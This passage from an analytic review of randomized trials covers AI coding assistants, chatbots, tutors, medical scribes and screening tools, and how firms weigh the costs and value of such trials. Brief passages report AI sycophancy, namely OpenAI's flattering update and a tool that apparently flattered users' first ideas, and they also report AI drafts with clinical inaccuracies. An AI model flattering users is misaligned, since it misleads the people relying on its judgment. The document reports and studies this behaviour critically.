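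Other trials suggest that the kind of task matters a lot. In an early experiment, mostly on freelancers, participants with Copilot finished a simple web server 56% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their real work, involving ten files in the company's own code. Those who used three AI features available in summer 2024 were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. All of Google's engineers already had access to the features, so the researchers told the control group to switch them off. A company can evidently still randomize after a launch, at least for the few hours one task takes.

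METR found that pull requests were of similar quality whether or not developers could use AI, and reviewers' comments led to about the same amount of further work. These projects have strict standards, and 75% of the developers read every line of code the AI wrote, so mistakes were likely to be caught. The finding is less reassuring for workplaces that check code less carefully. The developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which may leave more to maintain later. METR did not test for security flaws or loss of skill.

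Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% figure to other settings or later models, and by the end of 2026 it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the trial's data as an unreliable signal.

### Trials outside software

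*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The analysis covers 791 employees, who each spent a day in an online workshop developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

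Experts who did not know who had used AI scored each proposal from 1 to 10. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.12), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (0.11) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (0.12). One person with AI therefore did about as well as a pair without it. The evidence that AI helped pairs is weaker, since the difference between pairs with and without it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Individuals with AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as individuals without it did, and some of the higher scores may reflect the extra detail more than better ideas.

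The experiment recorded one possible harm. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the groups with AI. The researchers suggest that the tool may have flattered people's first thoughts, or that people knew ideas less well when they had not fully worked them out themselves. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the whole set was better. A one-day workshop can't show whether people's judgment would get worse over months of use or whether they would learn to choose better.

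In March and April 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a trial that looked more directly at skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether consultants could do data science, which most had no training in. One group received GPT-4 through ChatGPT and a short training session. The control group was trained to use ordinary resources such as Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. BCG randomly assigned 986 consultants, of whom 573 began and 487 finished both of their 90-minute tasks. Such heavy dropout could bias the comparison, but the two groups lost similar numbers and the main results held up in a check for uneven losses.

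The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on a prediction task. In coding, they came within 14 points of BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI.

Afterwards, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better. An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, concluded that the consultants retained little or no knowledge once they no longer had the tool. The newer version reports only that there was no evidence they were better at answering the questions. The cautious reading is right because the control group had also spent several hours practising, and five questions are a weak test of what either group learned. The trial shows that good work done with AI is poor evidence that a person has learned to do it alone, but not that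 anyone lost a skill they already had.

The experiment did find that using ChatGPT made people trust it too much. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems. On the four it could not solve, the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. This could matter more than the missing knowledge, since people who overrate a tool are less likely to check its work. In an earlier experiment at BCG, consultants with AI did worse than those without it on work beyond the model's abilities.

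Lobentanzer reviews a trial of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual methods. Nabla, one of the scribes, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Microsoft's DAX cut it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. Microsoft had advertised a saving of five minutes per patient encounter, but that figure included more than note-writing time. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which diluted any effect.

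The physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in the AI drafts. This is the most direct evidence of potential harm in any of these trials, because a wrong note can lead to wrong treatment. But doctors also make mistakes when they write their own notes, so these reports alone do not show that patients' records became less accurate.

### Company evidence on coding agents in 2026

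No company appears to have published a randomized trial of the coding agents its developers use in 2026. The available studies mostly follow one organization over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers two years at a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. They used Cursor and then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on licences or spending.

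This company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. As METR's researchers pointed out, AI can raise that count without more work getting done, and an engineer told to double it has a reason to make pull requests smaller. Anthropic also released three new models during the period, so even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the original decision to adopt AI. The company could have had a randomly chosen half of its teams start six months later. That would have helped account for the new models and the other changes at the company, but it would not have fixed the problem with the measure.

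Agents also change what a trial would need to test. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost all existing studies examine one developer using one assistant, and few examine a person directing a team of agents. In METR's trial, developers could read each suggestion before accepting it. When several agents work at once, there is much more code to review, and errors that reach the finished product become a more important outcome to measure than time per task.

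### Why these organizations were willing to randomize

Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer were each deciding what to do about Copilot and wanted to know whether it raised productivity. The tool was new enough that most developers did not yet expect to have it, and the company could give the control group access later. Cui and colleagues report that the designs depended on how many developers could take part, how long managers would wait, how soon the company needed an answer and what the trial would cost. The manufacturer's staggered rollout was an inexpensive compromise.

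Control groups in the other trials gave up even less. At Google, they went without AI for one task. Procter & Gamble's employees spent a day in a training program that they had reasons to join, and the company rewarded the best proposals in each group separately, so employees without AI did not compete against those with it. METR paid its developers $150 an hour.

Some of the organizations also stood to gain from publishing. Microsoft sells Copilot, and BCG sells advice to businesses. BCG's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, says its experiments are meant to help business leaders understand how people and AI should work together. OpenAI staff helped design the tasks in the BCG trial. These interests did not prevent unflattering results, but they help explain why the trials focused on what people could achieve with the tools.

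When licences are scarce, a lottery can be the fairest way to share them out. But the software company that told its engineers to double their output gave the tools to anyone who wanted them, and withholding them from a control group would have worked against that target.

The table dates each result by the tools tested. "SE" stands for standard error and "CI" for confidence interval.

| Trial and tools | Sample and assignment | Main result | Errors or other harm recorded |
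|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer; Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers, by person or team | 26% more pull requests among users (SE 10 points) | More approvals at Microsoft, more failed builds at Accenture; no security data |
| METR; Cursor with Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks, by task | 19% longer with AI (95% CI about 2% to 40%) | Similar quality after strict review; no test of security or skill |
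| Google; internal coding features, summer 2024 | 96 engineers, by person | About 21% faster (wide CI) | Code had to pass tests; no later follow-up |
| Procter & Gamble; GPT-4, mid-2024 | 791 employees, alone or in pairs | Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher (SE 0.11) | People with AI were worse at picking their best idea |
| BCG; GPT-4, spring 2024 | 573 consultants began, 487 analysed, by person | 49, 20 and 17 points higher on three tasks | No extra knowledge without the tool; more overconfidence in it |
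| UCLA; Nabla and DAX scribes, reviewed in early 2026 | 238 physicians, by person | Nabla 9.5% less time on notes (95% CI 1.8% to 17.2%); DAX no clear effect | Occasional clinically significant inaccuracies |

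## Randomized trials that measured harm or tested a safeguard

The workplace trials mostly recorded errors and overconfidence in passing. Fewer trials have made a possible harm their main outcome or randomized a safeguard while keeping the underlying AI the same.

### Four weeks of daily conversation with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults in the United States to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

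The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one of three chatbot forms with one of three conversation types. The chatbot used text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. Participants talked about whatever they liked, an assigned personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or an assigned impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

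The researchers did not assign how long people chatted beyond a five-minute daily minimum, which many ignored. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This is the trial's most worrying finding, but it is a correlation, because chat time was not randomized. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and be lonelier by the fourth. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that the link with extended use is not causal.

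People chatted for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes a day by text. Because they were randomly assigned, this difference supports the conclusion that the chatbot's design changed how long they used it.

That creates a problem for the other results, because the main analysis adjusts for minutes of use. Someone who spends six minutes a day with the engaging voice is typical of that group, while someone who types for six minutes is keener than most of the text group. Comparing these different kinds of people can bring back confounding that the random assignment had removed. An intention-to-treat analysis would not adjust for minutes. In the adjusted analysis, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. The coefficients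 are small, between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot makes people lonelier than they would be without it. Loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did socializing, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The Replika trial did have a comparison group without a chatbot, but it was small.

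The sample also included few of the users who raise the most concern. About 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. OpenAI's parallel analysis of logged conversations found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group, so an average across all users could hide that group's experience.

Researchers can indirectly randomize how much people use a system by randomly making it easier or harder to use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that varied the cost of asking an AI for help. Participants in the low-cost group asked significantly more often than those in the high-cost group. Their scores without AI later rose by 1.32 points, compared with 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.95 in the group with no AI. This order is consistent with heavy use hindering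 learning, but even the largest gap, between the low-cost and no-AI groups, could easily be due to chance. A chatbot company could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning daily limits or reminders to stop.

### A tutor that withheld answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a safeguard in a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

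KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented that loss.

A school that judged GPT Base by practice scores would have concluded that it worked. OpenAI had the same problem when it judged its sycophantic update by users' ratings and return visits. Asking the students would not have helped much either. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. The researchers found the harm only because they took the tool away and gave everyone the same test.

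Comparing GPT Base with the control group showed that plain access did harm, and comparing the two versions showed that the redesign helped. A company that gave every user one of the two versions would have no control group, so it could make only the second comparison.

GPT Tutor changed several things at once, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' material. Bastani and colleagues think that students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch", which fits PsyPost's account of students copying answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, trials like this randomize the interface and not how people think while using it, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Current models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so students would copy fewer wrong answers,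 but they can learn just as little from copying correct ones.

### Whether people lose skill or fail to gain it

Anthropic ran a similar test with adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn through a coding task with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be slight or very large.

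Developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. Delegating may well prevent learning, but the developers chose how to use the tool, and those who delegated everything may have been less interested or less able to begin with. To test whether delegating is the cause, Anthropic could randomly give developers either a version that writes the code or one that only explains it, much as Bastani and colleagues did.

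Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, objects that the task lasted just 35 minutes, and that the quiz followed immediately and excluded writing code, which is where AI helps most. The first two objections are strong, because the trial measured what people took in from a short exercise and nobody checked a month later. The third is weaker, because a developer who supervises an AI needs to be able to read and debug code even if the AI writes all of it. The trial showed that developers with AI learned less about something new, but it did not show that anyone lost a skill.

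Google's study of patent lawyers lasted much longer and had a more favourable result. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, 2026) randomly gave two-thirds of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms access to an AI drafting assistant for three months. Independent patent attorneys graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Drafts by the lawyers with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90.

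At the end, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI. The lawyers who had been using the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group, according to the newsletter The Signal, so three months of AI assistance seems to have improved their unaided judgment on average. The gain was concentrated among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them scored well and more scored poorly. Autor told Fortune that AI is a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

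There is too little evidence about junior lawyers to support that conclusion. Only 24 juniors did the unaided review, seven of them in the control group, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations. A result near zero would therefore be unsurprising whether the true effect on juniors was a gain of 0.45, as among seniors, or a loss of the same size.

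Google's aims also influenced the design. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), attributes the uneven split partly to recruiting constraints and partly to Google's "product user acquisition goals". Recruitment was the greater problem, because an even split among the 24 juniors would have cut the standard error only from 0.45 to 0.41. The registration allowed for up to 350 lawyers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 enrolled and 91 of them completed the full protocol. If lawyers who disliked the tool were more likely to drop out, the results from those who remained would be too favourable. Lichtenberg notes that Google conducted the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors.

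Other experiments found clearer benefits for beginners. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. The advantage was still there a week later. Students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores that day. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial of 968 people who practised empathic conversation with feedback from an AI and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

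These results don't really contradict the Turkish one. In the empathy trial, the learner did the work and the AI commented on it, whereas GPT Base let students skip the work. I expect that difference to matter more than whether AI was present, though no single trial has varied it across all these subjects. A company that wants to know whether its product harms learning will have to test it.

### Cancers that screening missed

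Medicine has the best examples of trials designed to measure a harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

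The AI saved work, but a single reader might miss a cancer that a second would have caught. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers used a non-inferiority design and decided in advance that the AI method would count as acceptably safe if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's.

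The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was low enough for the method to pass. Radiologists with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with no rise in false alarms.

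ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* turned this into a statement that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%. That is the point estimate, and the trial did not establish it, since the interval also includes no difference and a moderate increase. What MASAI did establish is a limit on the harm. Few trials of chatbots could give a comparable figure, because nobody has decided how much extra harm would be acceptable or recruited enough people to rule out more.

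The trial took almost five years from the first random assignment to publication, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The software remained worth evaluating throughout, but a chatbot company running a trial that long would replace its model many times before getting a result.

### An AI aid in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a safeguard against clinicians' mistakes. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to look for errors in the background while a clinician filled in the patient's record. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one offered advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert interrupted the visit until the clinician acknowledged it, but the clinician still made every decision.

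*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to have access, because different clinics serve different populations. Penda and OpenAI studied the results, and a separate randomized trial began days after their study ended. PATH (2025), a global health organization, had announced that trial in March, and its aim was to find out whether AI could improve the quality of care.

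| | Penda's rollout study | Later randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors that independent physicians found in a sample of visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no significant difference |

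In the rollout study, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings are good evidence that the records improved. But the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can make care look better than it is. Errors in taking the patient's history fell by 32%, but ratings of those errors depend heavily on the notes.

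The result also reflects Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the software. During the first month, clinicians with access left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than the control group would have. The effect grew after Penda responded by coaching clinicians, appointing a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and telling clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Clinicians who know that managers are tracking their alerts may take more care in general, so another clinic that only installed AI Consult might see a smaller benefit.

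Patients did not clearly do better with the AI tool. In follow-up calls during the rollout study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, mainly tested patient outcomes, with experts deciding which patients' treatment had failed. ReachMD reports that clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records, but treatment failed about equally often in both groups.

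The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, called the tool safe. The rollout study also found no case in which the AI's advice had directly harmed a patient. That is reassuring about obvious harm, but the figures for treatment failure are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points lower with AI to 0.8 higher, and the upper end would mean over a third more failures. The real interval is wider, because patients who saw the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial would not have met MASAI's standard of ruling out a 20% increase.

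### Why health systems randomize more readily

In both Sweden and Nairobi, the control group received ordinary care. Two radiologists read each mammogram in Sweden, and clinicians in Nairobi worked without AI alerts, so patients had no reason to feel deprived. Withholding a tool from professionals who already do the job without it is much easier than taking a popular chatbot away from its users.

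The organizations also had most of what a trial needs, including a way to follow up on patients' health. The MASAI trial could use a screening programme that invites women back and records their cancers. Penda already called patients eight days after a visit, though fewer than 40% answered. By contrast, a chatbot company knows how often people return but usually doesn't know whether they are well.

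Health research also has established approval procedures, while product teams at technology companies rarely have an ethics committee to ask. A Kenyan ethics committee reviewed Penda's rollout study and decided that patients did not need to consent separately, because the research used routine records and did not change the care they would have received during a phased rollout. Patients had already signed a general form allowing such use of their data, and they could withdraw. The clinicians gave written consent for a survey.

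Finally, the organization testing the tool had to deal with the results of its errors. A screening programme that misses cancers will treat those patients later. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies funded MASAI, so its sponsors had no product to sell. OpenAI, which did have a product to sell, funded Penda's rollout study and helped to analyse it.

Even in medicine, generative AI trials that follow patients are new. The Birmingham centre described the Kenyan trial, published in 2026, as one of the first in the world to test whether the technology improves patients' outcomes.

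### Warnings for chatbot users

For clinicians in the control group, Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts they would have received but did not show them. Penda could then compare how often each group left a serious problem unresolved, using the same definition of a problem for both. Shadow mode could also be useful well beyond clinics.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a similar warning on chatbot users. Their browser extension sends each exchange to a second AI model, by default from a different company, and marks replies that may be flattering, overconfident or invented, among other problems. In a two-week study of 45 frequent users, nearly all reported greater awareness of the possible harms, but the researchers did not find that awareness alone clearly changed their behaviour.

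All 45 people appear to have used the extension, and there is no sign of a control group. People who install a warning tool and then answer questions about AI risks may well report more awareness even if the tool has no effect. The lack of a behavioural change is also hard to interpret, since a two-week study of 45 users could easily miss a modest one.

Shadow mode would solve the first problem with little extra effort. The extension could check everyone's conversations but show the warnings only to a random half. The researchers could then see whether people who saw a warning were more likely to question a flattering reply or look up a doubtful fact. The control group would miss only a warning that may not work. The one exception would be when the second model found signs of immediate danger, because the researchers should not withhold that warning from anyone.

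### Description and statistical power in uplift studies

Human uplift studies test how much AI helps people with a task relevant to a danger. They are hard to run, so they are usually small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted a common, harmless procedure over about three days.

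Three people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one person without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff helped people who got stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that looking for statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would instead divide the task into stages that everyone attempts, take several objective measurements at each stage, and closely observe how people use the AI.

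In their pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could handle video and audio, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the final study avoided that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Such observations are attractive because, unlike a success rate, they can show a developer where the model helps, where it gets in the way and where a safeguard might work.

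But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit on the risk, and a description cannot provide one. Suppose five novices use a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate among such people were 45%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result, so 45% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Observing the five more carefully would not lower that limit, but if fifty novices all failed, it would fall to about 6%.

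Variation between people makes a group of five very uninformative, which is a reason to recruit more participants. Researchers could use the Los Alamos stages and observations in a larger randomized study. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves say that measuring the size of any uplift would take more people.

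## Time, cost and incentives inside the organization

A manager who wants a control group has to withhold the new system from some people. If the system works, those people go without its benefits until the trial ends. The manager learns whether the system works, but this helps only if the answer could change the decision. If a company would launch whatever the result, a trial only delays the launch.

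*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) advises organizations to ask what evidence from live users would change a decision. The advice comes from people who run experiments for a living, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### What a trial is worth

A hypothetical firm with 5,000 employees is considering an AI tool. There is a 90% chance that the tool is worth $1,000 per employee per year, net of its price, and a 10% chance that it loses the firm the same amount, perhaps because colleagues have to correct its mistakes. The expected value is $800 per employee per year, so without further information the firm should buy the tool for everyone.

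The firm could instead give the tool to a random half of the staff for six months. The other 2,500 employees would each forgo an expected $400 of benefit, so the trial would cost $1.0 million. There is a 10% chance that the tool turns out to be bad, in which case the firm would drop it and avoid losing $5 million a year, or $10 million over the next two years. The expected saving is therefore also $1.0 million, and the firm is indifferent between running the trial and skipping it.

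Now suppose the bad version also does $2,000 of harm per employee per year to people outside the firm, such as customers whose data leaks through insecure code or patients whose records contain errors. The bad tool then costs society $3,000 per employee per year, and finding out whether the tool is bad is worth $3.0 million. The trial also costs society less, because the tool's expected value falls to $600 and the control group gives up only $0.75 million. Society would gain $2.25 million from a trial that the firm has no financial reason to run.

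With these payoffs, the firm should run the trial only if it puts the chance of a bad tool at 10% or more, but from society's perspective the trial is justified at any chance above about 3.6%. A manager who is 95% sure that the tool works would therefore serve the firm's interests by skipping the trial, even though running it would be worthwhile for society.

The example assumes that the trial always gives the right answer and has no running costs, that the firm has no other way of learning, and that it would keep using the tool for two years after the trial. The table changes one thing at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars. The firm's columns ignore the harm to outsiders.

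| Change to the example | Worth to firm | Cost to firm | Worth to society | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| The trial misses 20% of bad tools and rejects 5% of good ones | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| The firm would discover a bad tool anyway, six months after the trial | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A newer tool replaces this one a year after the trial | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
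| The chance of a bad tool is 5% | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Only 500 employees go without | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

A trial's value to the firm falls quickly as its error rate rises, because most tools are good and even a 5% rate of false alarms loses a lot of benefit. If it would soon become clear anyway whether the tool is good, society also has little reason to want the trial. In the last row, by contrast, the firm can learn enough from a small control group and should run the trial, although a smaller group also makes mistakes more likely.

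The firm in this example wants to get rid of a bad tool because the firm loses money too. Suppose instead that the bad version earns the firm $1,000 per employee but costs outsiders $4,000. Society's figures stay the same, but the trial is now worthless to the firm, which would keep the tool whatever the result. Even if somebody else paid for the trial, the firm would have no financial reason to act on the result.

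### How large a test pays for itself

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, work out how many customers a company should test on if it only wants to maximize profit. The company tries two versions on n customers each and then gives the better performer to everyone else. A larger test picks the winner more reliably, but it gives more people the worse version along the way. If the company has no prior reason to prefer either version, the best size is

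n = √(N × r²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4

Here N is the total number of customers, and r is how much individual customers vary divided by how much the average results of different versions tend to vary. If r is 10, a company with 100,000 customers should test each of two versions on about 1,500 people, which uses 3% of its customers in all. A company with 10 million should use about 15,700 per version, or 0.3% in all. The share of customers needed for an experiment therefore shrinks as a company grows, and judged by this share alone, the largest chatbot companies have the weakest excuse for not experimenting.

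These tests are often much smaller than a conventional significance test would require. Feit and Berman reason that when two versions are nearly equal, choosing the worse one loses little profit. But this reasoning doesn't apply to harms that never appear in the profit figures, so a company can run all the experiments its business needs and still learn almost nothing about serious harm. A test on 1,500 people, for example, would probably include no case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

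### Confidence that the tool works

The 10% in the example is the manager's estimate, and companies that test their ideas usually find they were too optimistic. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*, by Colson, Sibley and Spiegel, reports that commonly 70% to 90% of tested ideas have no effect or move the measure in the wrong direction. Microsoft said that about a third of its ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Netflix, the effects of tested changes cluster around zero, according to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024).

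With Microsoft's proportions, the tool in the invented example would have an equal chance of gaining $1,000 per employee, having no effect or losing $1,000, so its expected value would be zero. The control group would give up nothing on average, and the trial would save an expected $3.3 million.

Those rates probably exaggerate the case for testing an AI tool. Colson and colleagues concede that the published figures cover a small subset of ideas, many of them changes to user interfaces or advertisements. Large websites have also made most of the easy improvements. A firm that has never had a coding assistant may gain more from one than Netflix gains from a new menu. Still, the developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a manager's confidence in a tool is weak evidence unless its effect has been measured.

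Long experience may not help people predict what will work. In Chicago Booth's *You Should Run More Experiments*, the marketing professor Oleg Urminsky describes a fundraising campaign for a Chicago art centre. Fundraisers with an average of ten years' experience mostly favoured a new wording for an offer to match donations. Urminsky and a colleague tested it on real donors, and participation fell. They repeated the test with 3,000 letters, and the new wording cut both participation and the money raised by about half. An earlier online survey had not revealed the problem. In the survey, 75% of respondents chose to donate from a possible prize, while about 5% of recipients of the first real letters gave anything.

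### Competition and usage mandates

Delaying a launch hurts a company more when a rival is about to launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after declaring a "code red" over competition from Google, and a six-month trial before release would not have been feasible. But a company can launch on schedule and still keep a holdback group, a randomly chosen set of users who don't get the new model at first.

Competition also shortens the life of each model, which leaves companies less time to use what they learn from a trial, and it gives them a reason to be discreet about their tests. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation*, a review by Auer, Ros and colleagues (2021), describes how researchers detected differences in servers' responses by repeatedly visiting websites. A competitor could spy on a company's tests in the same way. Chou and colleagues point out that AI makes new features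 cheaper to build while the supply of live users stays limited. A test of whether a chatbot makes people lonely has to compete for those users with tests of features that might bring in revenue.

Some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) or to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI and marks them down in quarterly reviews if they don't. The article attributes such rules mostly to managers' fear of missing out, though companies that sell AI tools also want to show that their own staff use them.

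A mandate leaves little room for a control group, because a manager who has ordered everyone to use AI has already made the decision a trial was supposed to inform. Usage figures then replace results, even though they are easy to inflate, as *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found at a medical-device company.

Some employers are reconsidering their push for staff to use more AI. Amazon has told its engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links the wider shift to rising costs. A trial is more valuable to a firm with such doubts, because the results could change whether it keeps spending heavily on AI.

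### Senior opinion, skills and infrastructure

People who study A/B testing call its usual alternative the HiPPO, short for "highest-paid person's opinion." Auer and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on experimentation in software companies and describe moving away from the HiPPO as a fundamental challenge. A manager who is used to deciding by judgment may ignore a result that contradicts it.

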